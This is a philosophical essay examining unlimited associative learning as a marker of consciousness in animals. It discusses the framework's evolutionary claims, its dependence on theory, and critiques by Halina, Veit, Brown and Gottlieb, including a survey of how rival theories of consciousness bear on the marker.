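Birch and colleagues say that the conjectured distribution of unlimited associative learning "hints at" three separate origins of consciousness, one each in vertebrates, arthropods and coleoid cephalopods. Arthropods are more closely related to nematodes than to vertebrates, and cephalopods are more closely related to gastropods (such as snails) and annelids (such as earthworms) than to arthropods or vertebrates. So if the common ancestor of all these groups had unlimited associative learning, nematodes, annelids and gastropods must each have lost it. That would take four changes, one gain and three losses, while three independent gains would take only three.

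With only these groups in the count, the difference is small and depends on animals that researchers have barely tested. If gastropods turned out to have unlimited associative learning, a single origin and separate origins would each need three changes. If annelids had it too, a single origin would need only two. Adding more groups that lack it would favour separate origins again. Brittle stars, which are fairly close relatives of vertebrates, may be one such group. The Transmitter's *cognition in brainless organisms is redefining what it means to learn* describes them among the brainless animals that can learn, but simple learning would not be enough to count as unlimited associative learning. The count also gives gains and losses equal weight, although a complex ability is probably easier to lose than to evolve.

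Even if unlimited associative learning evolved three times, consciousness may have evolved only once. The common ancestor of the three lineages might have had a capacity for simple experiences and passed it on to all of them before each evolved the learning independently. Consciousness had three origins only if the ancestors without the learning were not conscious. The marker cannot support that assumption, because the absence of unlimited associative learning is not evidence that an animal lacks consciousness.

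The date is easier to defend because it is only a latest possible date. If all or most living vertebrates have unlimited associative learning, they probably inherited it from an ancestor that lived in the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago. This assumes that it did not evolve several times among vertebrates. In a study cited in the primer, Rodríguez-Expósito and colleagues (2017) found that goldfish need the hippocampal part of their forebrain to link events separated in time, much as mammals need the hippocampus for trace conditioning. This offers some support for shared inheritance, since a common ancestor would naturally explain the similarity.

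Evidence from goldfish, pigeons, rats and rabbits can date the learning only to their last common ancestor, which lived more than 400 million years ago but after the Cambrian. Lampreys and hagfish split off earlier, so evidence from them would be much more informative. Ginsburg and Jablonka also argue from fossils that Cambrian arthropods and vertebrates had the brain architecture the learning requires, and so date it to the middle of the period. Well-preserved fossils can show the shape of a brain but not what the animal could learn, so this evidence depends on whether the proposed link between architecture and learning is correct. Coleoid cephalopods appeared well over 100 million years after the Cambrian, so the Cambrian date applies only to the first of the supposed origins.

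The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt had reached a similar date for vertebrates by a different method. Mallatt is broadly sympathetic to the framework but thinks one part of its evolutionary story is speculative. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that open-ended learning has a drawback, because an animal that reacts to part of a pattern will have many false alarms. It may flee from a vibration that once signalled a predator but now comes from something harmless, and frequent stress is bad for its health. The primer therefore predicts that the genes involved in learning evolved together with those that control stress and active forgetting. Mallatt replies that the link with stress still needs the most basic testing. Even a successful test would be evidence about the evolution of learning rather than of consciousness, since an unconscious learner could have the same false alarms.

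### Animals without the marker

Mallatt also wishes that Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka had said which organisms are not conscious. They answer that unlimited associative learning is a positive marker, so its absence doesn't show that an organism lacks consciousness, and that any gradual transition leaves borderline cases. Biologists can agree that a bacterium is alive and a sugar molecule is not, but may reasonably disagree about a simple chemoton without a self-copying molecule. Similarly, Birch and colleagues think researchers could agree that something is not conscious if it has none of the properties on any well-supported list of sufficient conditions.

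That answer is consistent, but it leaves out the animals people are most likely to ask about. Sea slugs and nematodes have simple versions of some hallmarks, which puts them in the grey area, where the framework gives no reason to think they are conscious or that they are not.

Louis Irwin, another biologist, finds it credible that the consciousness needed for unlimited associative learning would have all eight hallmarks. But animals that lack some of them might still have limited sentience, in which case the marker would identify a stage after sentience first appeared, when evolution could sustain consciousness.

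Jablonka and Ginsburg call the consciousness that accompanies this learning "minimal". In their 2025 paper they argue that its benefits include recognising complex patterns, recalling a scene from a part of it, and keeping a plan in mind after the stimulus that prompted it has gone. These benefits could explain why evolution preserved this form of consciousness once it appeared, but they do not show that it was the simplest form, since an animal that felt only pain might have no use for most of these abilities. Irwin's suggestion is compatible with the Cambrian date, but it means the first experiences could be much older.

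## Whether the marker depends on its authors' own theory

If the first experiences are much older than unlimited associative learning, the marker can still be reliable, but Ginsburg and Jablonka's wider account of consciousness faces a serious problem. Besides treating this kind of learning as evidence of experience, they think that associative learning helped to cause the burst of animal evolution in the Cambrian period, that consciousness evolved because natural selection favoured open-ended learning, and that consciousness consists of the processes behind the learning. A critic who says that the marker depends on a theory might mean any of these claims, about history, function or constitution. We can test whether the marker needs a particular claim by supposing that the claim is false and asking whether the learning would still be evidence of experience.

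### Learning and the Cambrian explosion

During the Cambrian explosion, animals diversified rapidly into many new forms and ways of life. Ginsburg and Jablonka propose that associative learning, both limited and unlimited, was one of its main causes. An animal that learns can change its behaviour within its lifetime. It can discover that an unfamiliar shape means food, or that a place is dangerous, and so live where its ancestors could not. Birch and colleagues write that learning produced better predators, choosier mates and prey that was harder to catch. Other species then had to adapt or die out, which led to evolutionary arms races. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* adds that diversification should be most evident in groups with unlimited associative learning and in groups that interacted with them.

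This learning also caused false alarms, because an animal could react to only part of a pattern. Birch and colleagues call this problem over-learning. It is hard to avoid because fleeing from something harmless is less harmful than being injured, a point that Randolph Nesse named the smoke detector principle. Birch and colleagues predict active forgetting, in which the nervous system removes memories instead of leaving them to fade, as well as limits on the stress response and on passing the effects of stress to offspring. Such inheritance should be more common in flatworms and nematodes, whose learning is limited, than in animals with unlimited associative learning. They also expect that penis worms, which seem to have lost their brain during evolution, may have lost genes for sophisticated stress responses. In 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg suggested that excessive suffering was greatest in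 the first conscious animals, and that active forgetting has only partly relieved it.

The marker does not depend on the claim that learning drove the Cambrian explosion. Birch and colleagues call that claim "logically independent" of the core of their framework, and they do not think that experiments can test it. If geologists showed that rising oxygen levels explained the whole explosion, bees would still learn as they do now, and their learning would still require the same mechanisms. The marker also comes before the evolutionary theory in the 2019 book's reasoning. As Birch describes it, Ginsburg and Jablonka use the marker to work out which animals are conscious, and then use that distribution to defend their view of how consciousness evolved.

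The argument for the marker does depend on a different claim about evolution, that unlimited associative learning could not have evolved without all eight hallmarks of consciousness. If the learning evolved three times, this claim has to hold in each lineage. If the ancestors of octopuses had evolved it with a nervous system that never broadcast information back to its sources, the marker would be unreliable for octopuses, even if it worked for mammals.

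Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025) also claim that conscious animals have shaped other species through "mental selection", meaning choices guided by perceptions and feelings. One of their examples is the giant prickly stick insect. Its young resemble the ants in whose nest they hatch, and the adults resemble crumpled leaves. They argue that such detailed mimicry could evolve only if the ants and the adults' predators could perceive complex patterns, so it is a sign that conscious animals did the selecting. But the mimicry is direct evidence only that those animals could tell good copies from poor ones. Inferring experience from this ability relies on the marker, so the mimicry cannot independently support the marker.

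### Whether consciousness evolved for learning

The functional claim is more closely connected to the marker. The 2016 paper describes unlimited associative learning as the driver of the evolution of consciousness, and Jablonka and Ginsburg repeated the claim in 2025. They see consciousness as a system with goals of its own, and learning as one of the functions that serve those goals rather than the sole purpose of consciousness. In 2016 they and Bronfman compared consciousness with life. A cell's membrane has a function because it helps the cell survive and reproduce, but they think it is a mistake to ask what life itself is for.

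The 2025 paper describes these goals as the satisfaction of felt needs. Its example, from Derek Denton, is a thirsty antelope at a water hole surrounded by predators. The antelope feels relief many minutes before the water has restored the balance of salt in its body, so it can stop drinking and leave. The feeling is useful because the state of the body alone would not stop the drinking in time.

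Suppose consciousness evolved for some other purpose, such as choosing between hunger and safety, and unlimited associative learning developed later in animals that were already conscious. The marker would still be correct, because every animal capable of this learning would be conscious. It could also be correct if consciousness were an evolutionary by-product with little or no benefit, as some theories mentioned by Gottlieb hold. A by-product can still always be present, as engine noise is when a lorry is moving.

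The marker fails if consciousness arose after unlimited associative learning and for a different purpose. Some animals would then have had this kind of learning without conscious experience, and their descendants might still be like that. So the marker requires consciousness to have been present by the time the learning was complete in each lineage, but it doesn't depend on why consciousness was present.

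Good evidence that natural selection produced consciousness as part of producing unlimited associative learning would support the marker, because the two must then have arrived together. But in 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg reason in the opposite direction, saying that if one accepts the marker, the advantages of the learning are also some of the functions of consciousness. This gives someone who doubts the marker no reason to accept it. The inference is also hasty, because a capacity can require something that evolved for another reason. A bird needs lungs to sing, but the benefits of song do not explain why lungs evolved.

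### Whether the mechanisms of learning make up consciousness

Birch and colleagues present the marker as compatible with many theories, yet they write in the primer that the mechanisms behind unlimited associative learning "constitute" consciousness in living organisms. They explain that this means the mechanisms are its building blocks and are sufficient for it under the actual laws of nature. Neither claim implies the other. Flour is a building block of bread but is not enough to make it, and thunder is a sufficient sign that there has been lightning but is not part of it.

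The marker depends only on the claim that the mechanisms are sufficient for experience, but this is hard to establish in other species because the direct evidence that experience accompanies the mechanisms comes from people. If the mechanisms make up experience, a bee that has them has experience, however different its brain is from ours. If they only accompany experience in people, a researcher needs a separate reason to think that a bee also has whatever does make it up. The marker could still be reliable without the claim about constitution, but rejecting that claim removes the simplest reason for trusting the marker in animals unlike us.

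### From a theory to a neutral marker

Ginsburg and Jablonka did not always present the marker as theory-neutral. The 2016 paper refers to "our theory" and calls its account of which animals are conscious a theory-driven prediction. The 2020 primer keeps the marker but drops or loosens many of the claims that accompanied it.

| | 2016 paper | 2020 primer |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the learning | Marker, driver and earliest lasting form of consciousness | Positive marker |
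| Properties of consciousness | Seven, each necessary and together sufficient | Eight, together sufficient; none claimed as necessary |
| Mechanism | Hierarchical prediction, with signals passing up and down | No specific mechanism required |
| Animals with only some features of the learning | Cannot remain conscious over evolutionary time | Left open |

The last row shows a large change between the 2016 theory and the primer. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka argued in 2016 that a simple cell-like system with only limited heredity might be alive but would eventually go extinct. Similarly, they thought an animal might have some experience without unlimited associative learning, but its lineage would not keep that experience for long, because only selection for the learning could maintain it. They did call the marker positive, but their examples of conscious creatures without the learning were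 newborn babies and children born without most of the cortex, who belong to a species that has it. The 2016 theory came close to implying that a lineage that had never had the learning would not be conscious, which the primer does not imply.

The earlier paper also disagreed with other theories. It accepted that consciousness may require a high degree of integrated information, but denied that this was enough without flexible values and goals. It also rejected Feinberg and Mallatt's division of consciousness into separate types, one for emotions, one for the outside world and one for the inside of the body. On the 2016 theory, every conscious state involves sensation, movement, memory and value. In the primer, Birch and colleagues describe only higher-order theories as clearly incompatible with the framework. They invite anyone who thinks that all living things are conscious to propose a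 simpler marker, which researchers could then assess in the same way.

By giving up these claims, Birch and colleagues made the marker available to people who doubt that the brain works by hierarchical prediction, or that consciousness needs all the listed properties. But they also gave up an explanation of how experience arises. The 2016 theory named the interactions that were supposed to produce experience, so researchers could look for those interactions in an animal whose learning was hard to test. Researchers who rely on the primer have to accept that a list of properties is sufficient for experience without an account of how the properties produce it.

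In 2025, Jablonka and Ginsburg returned to a more theoretical account, which they call an "evolution-based theory of consciousness". They state that the functions one attributes to consciousness depend on one's theory. They also write that before unlimited associative learning evolved, the world had no composite, integrated patterns that anyone could feel, and they compare that world to a forest in which a tree falls without making a sound. Strictly, this allows for simpler feelings, but the comparison suggests that there was no experience at all, which a positive marker cannot establish. Birch co-authored the primer but not the 2016 or 2025 papers, which may explain part of the difference between the primer and those papers.

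A researcher can believe a theory and still offer an argument that doesn't rely on it. The marker depends on its authors' theory only if the argument for the marker fails without that theory.

### Clusters and clutters

In *Evolutionary Transition Markers and the Origins of Consciousness* (2022), Marta Halina, Harrison and Klein argue that the unlimited associative learning framework is plausible only if it includes commitments about the mechanisms responsible for consciousness. Without these commitments, they say, the framework can't be used to decide important edge cases or to distinguish a cluster of properties sufficient for consciousness from a mere collection of properties.

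1. A good marker should help with disputed cases, and the properties behind it should belong together.
2. Only a claim about mechanisms can show that the properties belong together, or which of them matters when an animal has some and lacks others.
3. The framework makes no claim about which mechanisms are responsible for consciousness.
4. Therefore the framework cannot do what a good marker should do unless someone adds such a claim.

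The worry about clutter arises because a list of conditions can be sufficient for consciousness even if some of them are irrelevant. Suppose the eight hallmarks are sufficient. Then the eight hallmarks plus red blood are also sufficient, since adding a condition can't change that. Red blood is obviously irrelevant, but some of the original eight could be too. Knowing that the whole list is sufficient doesn't reveal which hallmarks matter, and this problem gets worse as the list gets longer.

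The primer tentatively places gastropods among the animals without unlimited associative learning, but the 2016 paper made a possible exception for the land snail *Helix* and the land slug *Limax*. Both have procerebral lobes, brain structures involved in fairly advanced learning, including blocking and second-order conditioning. Their memory for smells also resembles that of mammals at several stages of processing.

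If further experiments found that *Helix* can link smells across a gap and quickly revise their values, but can never learn that a mixture means something different from its ingredients, the snail would have most of the five features but lack one. By the primer's definition, it would not have unlimited associative learning, so the marker would leave open whether it is conscious. The list of hallmarks would not settle the question either, because the snail may not bind features into a single object, and the premise that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness applies only to animals with all eight.

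A claim about which mechanisms produce consciousness would imply an answer about whether the snail is conscious. If feelings of good and bad are the basis of consciousness, and the snail's flexible values involve the right mechanism, then it is conscious despite its failure with mixtures. If experience arises only when the brain binds features together, the snail is not conscious. The 2016 theory would also imply this, since binding was one of the properties it treated as necessary. These answers conflict, but a researcher could use each claim to decide what to look for in the snail's brain.

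Birch and colleagues could reply, as they did to Mallatt, that a gradual transition leaves borderline cases. But the snail may not be a borderline case. Chemists who disagree about whether a very simple chemoton is alive may know everything it does and differ only about what to call it. With the snail, we don't know which abilities matter. It might be definitely conscious or definitely not, and we could not use the framework to find out which.

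One reply to the charge of clutter is that a hallmark belongs on the list only if an animal needs it for unlimited associative learning, which rules out red blood. If the five features of this learning also form a natural cluster, there is good reason to think that the abilities on the list are parts of one learning system. But that does not show that every part contributes to experience. An animal might need a memory store to learn, for instance, while its experiences depended entirely on something else.

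A better reply is that the marker doesn't need to identify which hallmarks are responsible for consciousness. If having all eight is sufficient, an animal with all eight is conscious whichever of them are responsible. This protects the positive verdict in clear cases, and Halina and her co-authors' objection about clutter does not refute it. But whether a bee is a clear case depends on how basic a form of each hallmark counts. Deciding that requires some idea of what each hallmark contributes, which a theory of mechanisms is meant to supply. The objection therefore applies to bees as well as snails, even if bees have every hallmark in some form.

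Birch and colleagues could also accept the objection and make their minimal architecture part of the argument. They would then have a mechanism, but anyone who rejected it could reject the marker too. Halina and colleagues recommend this kind of return to earlier theory-heavy approaches. It would make the framework more informative and easier to test, but researchers would face Birch's dilemma again about how demanding a theory should be. If it meant returning to the 2016 theory, they would also have to defend hierarchical prediction, that theory's least supported part.

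### If consciousness evolved for something else

People who start from evolution don't all arrive at the same marker. Walter Veit, in *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023), agrees with Ginsburg and Jablonka that research on consciousness has neglected its evolutionary origins, and he thinks evolutionary biology is the one theory on which a biological approach should not be neutral. But he begins by asking which new way of life first made consciousness worth having. In an endorsement of the book, the philosopher Keith Frankish describes Veit's answer as an ancient system of evaluation that evolved to help early animals choose among actions.

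In *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Veit (2022) proposes the pathological complexity thesis. Pathological complexity is, roughly, the complexity of the trade-offs that an animal's body and way of life force on it. An animal may have to choose between eating and hiding, or between repairing its body and finding a mate. It can make such choices well if it compares these different needs in a common currency, and on an account like Veit's, feelings of good and bad provide one.

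A researcher who started from this account would look first for trade-offs. For example, an animal might put up with a weak electric shock to keep a good shelter, but leave if the shock gets stronger or the shelter is poor. Such an animal appears to weigh harm against safety, and it could do so without learning anything about compound stimuli. *The Explanandum*, a chapter of Veit's book, reproduces a table by Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton that sorts tests by the aspect of consciousness they might reveal. The table lists trade-offs and outcome devaluation under the richness of an animal's evaluations, and trace conditioning and reversal learning under the richness of its perceptions. It therefore separates tests that count as evidence of one capacity in the unlimited associative learning framework. Someone who thinks consciousness began with evaluation has reason to give some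 of these tests more weight than others.

A single neuron could do this weighing by adding up one signal for damage and another for shelter, but few people would regard that as experience. Veit would need to say how complex the weighing must be to count as a marker. Birch and colleagues face the same kind of problem with their basic hallmarks.

Someone can also choose a different marker and still accept unlimited associative learning as one. According to the 2016 paper, this learning needs a common currency for rewards and punishments, and Birch and colleagues predict that animals capable of it will make sensible trade-offs. If they are right, an animal that meets their standard will usually meet an evaluation-based standard too. Someone who held Veit's view could accept their marker as reliable but think that this kind of learning appeared long after consciousness began.

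Other accounts could be harder to reconcile with the marker. *The social origins of consciousness* (2025) proposes that consciousness has a social function. It cites evidence that animals of many species choose bodily pain over social pain in preference tests, and suggests testing how salient social stimuli are to an animal and whether it attributes agency where there is none. The marker could still be right if social life gave rise to consciousness in simple animals before unlimited associative learning evolved. But if consciousness evolved only in social lineages, a solitary species with no social ancestors might have unlimited associative learning without being conscious.

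*Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that consciousness first evolved to combine information into an estimate of the state of the world and of the animal. This estimate would help the animal choose its next action and work out which earlier action had led to a reward. Such a system could support much of unlimited associative learning, and the theory, like Ginsburg and Jablonka's, includes a workspace and a model of the world. But the paper takes no clear position on whether such learning must be conscious, and it allows that the hippocampus and neighbouring entorhinal cortex might support many kinds of flexible learning without consciousness.

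## Whether rival theories of consciousness accept the marker

In the primer, Birch and colleagues claim to have found a "hidden consensus" among researchers who disagree about what consciousness is. They think these researchers would generally accept that a living organism with all eight hallmarks is conscious. In their view, much of the disagreement is about which hallmarks a creature could lack and still have experiences. For example, global workspace theorists think consciousness requires broadcast, while recurrent processing theorists do not. But an animal with all eight hallmarks should have both the broadcast and the perceptual processing that these theories require, so both groups should count it as conscious.

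In their 2021 reply to critics, Birch and colleagues explain why they expected so much agreement. If a theory treats some condition as enough for consciousness, that condition plus several others must also be enough. Recurrent processing theory requires only a certain kind of perceptual processing, so its defenders should find the hallmarks more than sufficient. The philosopher Ned Block links experience to a fragile short-term memory, which an animal would need to combine information across short gaps. Merker's midbrain theory requires less than the full set of hallmarks. Integrated information theorists should agree too, provided they accept that an evolved animal with all the hallmarks would have at least some integrated information.

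### The higher-order objection

The primer admits one clear exception, higher-order theories, because the list leaves out the ability to represent one's own mental states.

Brown and colleagues argue that the omission is fatal. Someone who perceives a masked image subliminally is wholly unaware of perceiving it, and sincerely denies having done so. Brown and colleagues infer that when a perception is conscious, the perceiver must be aware of it in some suitable way. Experimenters rely on this awareness whenever they ask people what they saw, because nobody can report a state without being aware of it. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka also treat verbal report as the test of consciousness in humans, so on this argument they cannot dismiss the awareness as an extra requirement that some theorists have added.

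Brown and colleagues then argue that each hallmark can occur without consciousness, or at least has no necessary connection with it. Peripheral vision, they say, is often conscious although it lacks global accessibility. The visual system binds motion to contrast before anyone consciously sees what is moving. People can attend to objects that they do not consciously perceive. The cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement, unconsciously combines signals over time. Even an immune response distinguishes self from other. Brown and colleagues concede that the eight hallmarks together might still produce experience, but they see no reason to expect it from features that "have almost nothing to do with one another".

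As that concession suggests, the survey of single hallmarks proves little, because hallmarks that are each insufficient for consciousness could still be sufficient together. The complaint that the hallmarks are unrelated was a fair criticism of the primer, but Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka answered it in 2021 with a minimal architecture that shows how they could work together. This does not establish that a creature with this architecture has experiences, so Brown and colleagues can still ask for an argument that it does.

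Their own argument from reports is also incomplete. A person who says "I saw a flower" must be aware of having seen it, but that awareness may be necessary only for the report. A bee might consciously see the flower without being aware that it sees it. If people sometimes had experiences like that, they could not report them, and an experimenter would classify the experiences as unconscious. Experiments that rely on reports therefore can't easily show whether this awareness makes a state conscious or only makes a conscious state reportable.

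In the primer, Birch and colleagues answer higher-order theories briefly, saying that defenders of these theories have no convincing evidence that consciousness needs the extra ability and struggle to explain why it should. The 2021 reply argues from an example. Suppose someone sees a blue sky but has the higher-order thought that she is seeing a red one. If her experience is blue, the thought adds nothing to what it is like, and it is hard to see why consciousness would need it. If her experience is red, then thoughts determine what experiences are like. But people can see far more shades of colour than they have concepts for, so thoughts seem too coarse to do this.

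A higher-order theorist could reply that the thought makes a state conscious without determining its content. In a similar theory, called perceptual reality monitoring, the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau proposes that a mechanism in the brain makes some sensory representations conscious by marking them as reliable reflections of the world at that moment. The content still comes from the sensory representation, so the sky looks blue. Birch and colleagues think their framework is compatible with Lau's theory, but they doubt that his theory is a higher-order one, because the mark does not represent the sensory state. They also think Lau has more to explain about emotions, imagination, memories and afterimages, where nothing in the surroundings matches the experience.

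The argument about the sky may be a good reason to reject some higher-order theories, but it does not show that those theories are compatible with the marker. Someone who finds the argument only fairly persuasive still has a reason to doubt that the hallmarks are sufficient, and their confidence in the marker depends on how likely the higher-order theories are to be wrong.

### Naming no theory is not enough

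Gottlieb thinks the disagreement extends well beyond higher-order theories. He mainly criticizes the use of unlimited associative learning in Birch's theory-light approach, which assumes only that conscious perception facilitates some cluster of cognitive abilities. He grants for the sake of argument that every theory accepts this assumption, but theories could still disagree completely about which abilities belong in the cluster.

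Gottlieb illustrates the problem with an invented ability called "schlearning". The claim that consciousness facilitates schlearning can be stated without mentioning any theory. But if only one theory is compatible with the claim, anyone who looks for schlearning in bees is relying on that theory, whether or not they say so. A marker is ecumenical, in Gottlieb's sense, only if it counts as evidence of consciousness under most of the relevant theories. He therefore asks what each theory implies about unlimited associative learning.

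He begins with one of the five features, trace conditioning. He reasons that if the five form a natural cluster with shared mechanisms, then whatever one of them needs, the others need too, so a conclusion about trace conditioning applies to all five.

Gottlieb then reduces the hallmarks to one, global access. Trace conditioning seems to need attention, since people fail at it when a task distracts them. Many researchers think deliberate attention is necessary for global access, and some think it is also sufficient when the sensory signal is strong enough. Globally accessible information is also integrated, because a workspace combines information from separate processes. A workspace contains representations, and theorists usually include an evaluative system among the processes connected to it, so global access seems to involve several of the other hallmarks. Gottlieb adds that trace conditioning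 requires an animal to hold the first stimulus in working memory during the gap before the second, which he equates with having it in the workspace. The question is then whether global access to a stimulus is evidence that the animal is conscious of it.

The answer depends on what counts as evidence. On a simple account, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Gottlieb finds this too weak, because a fact could raise the probability from 1 per cent to 2 per cent without giving anyone good reason to believe the hypothesis. A high probability is not enough either, as he shows with an example adapted from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which a man called Carmichael regularly takes his wife's birth control pills. Given that he takes them, he is extremely unlikely to become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason.

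Following Achinstein, Gottlieb requires an explanatory connection as well. For an animal S, a stimulus x and a threshold k, which Achinstein sets at one half, both of these conditions must hold:

P(S is conscious of x | S has global access to x) > k

P(consciousness of x and global access to x are explanatorily connected | S has both) > k

The first condition is that an animal with global access to a stimulus is probably conscious of it. The second is that when an animal has both, one probably helps to explain the other, in either direction. Global access might make the animal conscious of the stimulus, or being conscious of it might help the stimulus to gain access. Nearly all of Gottlieb's verdicts depend on the second condition.

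### What each theory implies

The global workspace theory meets both conditions easily, because it says that a perception becomes conscious by entering the workspace.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz's theory of attended intermediate representations also passes. Intermediate representations fall between the earliest stages of perception, which register small details, and later stages, which sort things into categories. Prinz holds that such a representation is conscious when the subject attends to it, and that attention makes it available to working memory. If it then enters working memory, it does so partly because it already met the conditions for being conscious. But Gottlieb notes that Prinz classifies his theory as a kind of workspace theory, so its support may not broaden the agreement much.

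Gottlieb argues that recurrent processing theory fails because it treats access as separate from the loops that make a perception conscious. A person could then have an experience that never reached the workspace, or have access to information without experiencing it. Defenders of the theory often say that attention explains access and can occur unconsciously. Gottlieb also considers the neuroscientist Rafael Malach's version, which links complex experiences to activity across many areas of the cortex. Even on that version, Gottlieb says, access may help explain changes in what a complex experience is like, but not why there is an experience at all.

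Classical higher-order theories fail because people can hold something in working memory without being aware of their own mental state, and because such awareness does not help information enter working memory. Gottlieb's example is trace conditioning in fruit flies. Even if this required a global workspace, the best-known higher-order theory would also require a fly to have concepts of its mental states and of itself, and he finds no evidence that insects can think about themselves this way. He does not think these theories restrict consciousness to humans. Cleaner fish have passed the mirror test, which many researchers regard as evidence of self-awareness.

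Gottlieb thinks an explanatory connection is more plausible on Lau's perceptual reality monitoring theory. On this theory, the mechanism that marks a perception as reliable also controls how perception influences thought, so a perception could gain access to the rest of the mind because the mechanism has marked it.

Integrated information theory is harder to classify. Its usual version identifies consciousness with integrated information. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who defends it, says a nearly silent cortex could support an experience without processing any information. Gottlieb concludes that on this version consciousness has no strict psychological function and probably does not explain access. A weaker version, which uses integrated information only as a sign of consciousness, may be compatible with the marker, but Gottlieb does not count it, because it does not explain what makes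 a perception conscious.

According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, and this model leads people to claim that they are conscious. Gottlieb excludes this theory too, because Graziano presents it as an account of those claims rather than of how experience arises. Some of its supporters think phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, in which case nothing could be accurate evidence that an animal has it. One could adapt the theory to explain real experience, but Gottlieb doubts that it would then support the marker, since the theory allows attention and awareness to occur without each other.

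The human workspace depends on the cortex, but Merker's midbrain theory places the basis of experience in much older structures. On his theory, access to the workspace does not make a perception conscious. Gottlieb finds it hard to see how a midbrain theorist could accept either that access explains consciousness or that consciousness explains access.

Panpsychism is compatible with the marker, but Gottlieb does not count this as support for it. His test includes only theories that distinguish conscious from non-conscious perception, because the facilitation hypothesis is about that difference. Panpsychism is a view about the basic nature of matter, on which the smallest parts of a bee have some form of experience. It leaves open whether those experiences combine into an experience that belongs to the bee. A panpsychist has to settle that question separately, and could accept or reject the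 marker as a guide.

The table sets Gottlieb's verdicts beside what Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka say or imply about the same theories.

| Theory | Is global access evidence of consciousness? (Gottlieb) | Are the eight hallmarks enough? (Birch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Yes | Yes |
| Attended intermediate representations | Yes, but perhaps a kind of workspace theory | Not discussed |
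| Perceptual reality monitoring | Plausibly | Compatible |
| Recurrent processing | No | Yes |
| Classical higher-order theories | No | No |
| Integrated information, usual version | Probably not | Yes, if the animal has some integrated information |
| Attention schema | Does not count | Not discussed |
| Midbrain theory | No | Yes |
| Panpsychism | Does not count | Can accept |

The two columns differ most on recurrent processing, integrated information and midbrain theory, partly because they cover different questions. A midbrain theorist can believe that any animal with all eight hallmarks is conscious while denying that global access has anything to do with consciousness.

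### What the reduction to global access leaves out

Gottlieb's reduction makes his survey manageable, but it leaves out hallmarks that are important in the theories he says reject the marker. Recurrent processing theorists focus on how the visual system combines features into objects, which is closest to the hallmark of binding. Midbrain theorists focus on how an animal represents itself as a moving body, which Irvine connects with intentionality, agency, embodiment and self–other registration. Global access does not obviously include any of these hallmarks except a general capacity to represent things.

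A theorist could deny that global access is evidence of consciousness and still accept unlimited associative learning as evidence, because such learning also requires something else that the theorist considers important. Similarly, being old enough to drive is poor evidence that someone can drive, but a driving licence is better evidence because its holder must also have passed a test.

Trace conditioning was a poor choice to represent what the package indicates about broadcast. The primer links trace conditioning to integration over time, through working memory or fragile short-term memory, and links global accessibility to learning that combines several senses. Irvine makes the same pairings. Trace conditioning indicates even less about binding, which learning about compounds tests more directly. Gottlieb could answer that if the features share mechanisms, as the cluster claim holds, trace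 conditioning should be as good a guide as any other feature. But the primer describes the features as "partially overlapping capacities", which allows each to have some requirements of its own.

This correction strengthens the case for the marker under some theories more than others. Birch and colleagues suggest that telling novel compounds apart may well depend on the perceptual processing that recurrent processing theory emphasises. They are replying to the philosopher Carlos Montemayor, who thinks that attention, which can be unconscious, fully explains unlimited associative learning. If they are right about compounds, recurrent processing theorists have a reason, obscured by Gottlieb's reduction, to accept the marker. The case that midbrain theorists should accept it is weaker, because it depends on the learning requiring a model of the moving body, which Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka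 have not shown.

The correction can also weaken the case for the marker. Gottlieb wins the support of workspace theorists by assuming that trace conditioning requires global access, but a simpler, local trace might bridge the gap between the stimuli. In fruit flies, the activity that outlasts the image occurs in a ring of neurons, and nobody has shown that the ring broadcasts anything widely. If local activity is enough, trace conditioning alone would not be good evidence of consciousness even on the workspace theory, and the marker's defenders would have to rely on the other features of unlimited associative learning.

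### Whether evidence has to explain

Gottlieb's second condition is stricter than his example requires. Carmichael was never going to become pregnant, so learning that he takes the pills doesn't change the probability that he will. A rule that evidence must both raise the probability of a hypothesis and make it high would exclude the pills without any requirement about explanation. The example therefore gives no reason to reject a reliable correlate that does raise the probability.

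Many useful signs neither cause nor result from what they indicate. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm because a drop in air pressure accounts for both. Unlimited associative learning could similarly be evidence of consciousness if the same mechanisms produced both. Gottlieb considers this possibility but doubts that it works. He says that if very different mechanisms can produce consciousness, it is not obvious that those found in one species would provide the connection in another. He also says that several theories are deliberately framed without reference to mechanisms in the brain. These are good reasons for caution about extending the correlation from people to bees, but they do not show that a correlation without a direct explanation could never be evidence.

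The requirement applies better to Birch's theory-light approach. Birch describes facilitation as a causal relation between conscious perception and the abilities it helps, so anyone who uses the facilitation hypothesis has already accepted that consciousness helps to explain those abilities. Gottlieb is therefore entitled to challenge that approach by asking whether, on each theory, consciousness helps to produce the learning.

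Even so, some of his negative verdicts are too quick. Smoking explains many cases of lung cancer, although some smokers never get it and some people who get it never smoked. So experience and access could each occur without the other and one might still explain the other, which he denies. His own condition applies only to cases in which both are present. On recurrent processing theory, the loops that make a perception conscious might also make it richer or more stable, and so more likely to reach the workspace. Birch similarly suggests that processes before global broadcast could provide it with informationally rich inputs. He thinks integrated information theory could allow this too, if perception in the most integrated part of the brain provides such inputs. Koch's silent cortex shows that on this theory experience can occur without information processing, but an active cortex might be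 different.

These replies show only that the theories are compatible with an explanatory connection, not that they predict one. Gottlieb's condition requires the connection to be probable. To meet it, recurrent processing theorists would have to show that the loops usually help information gain access, and an opponent could answer that attention alone explains the access.

### A guarantee and a symptom

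The primer also makes a stronger claim than Birch's theory-light paper. If the primer's two premises are true, any animal capable of unlimited associative learning is certain to be conscious. Birch treats his cluster of abilities only as evidence of consciousness, as symptoms are evidence of a disease. Gottlieb acknowledges this difference and tests the weaker claim.

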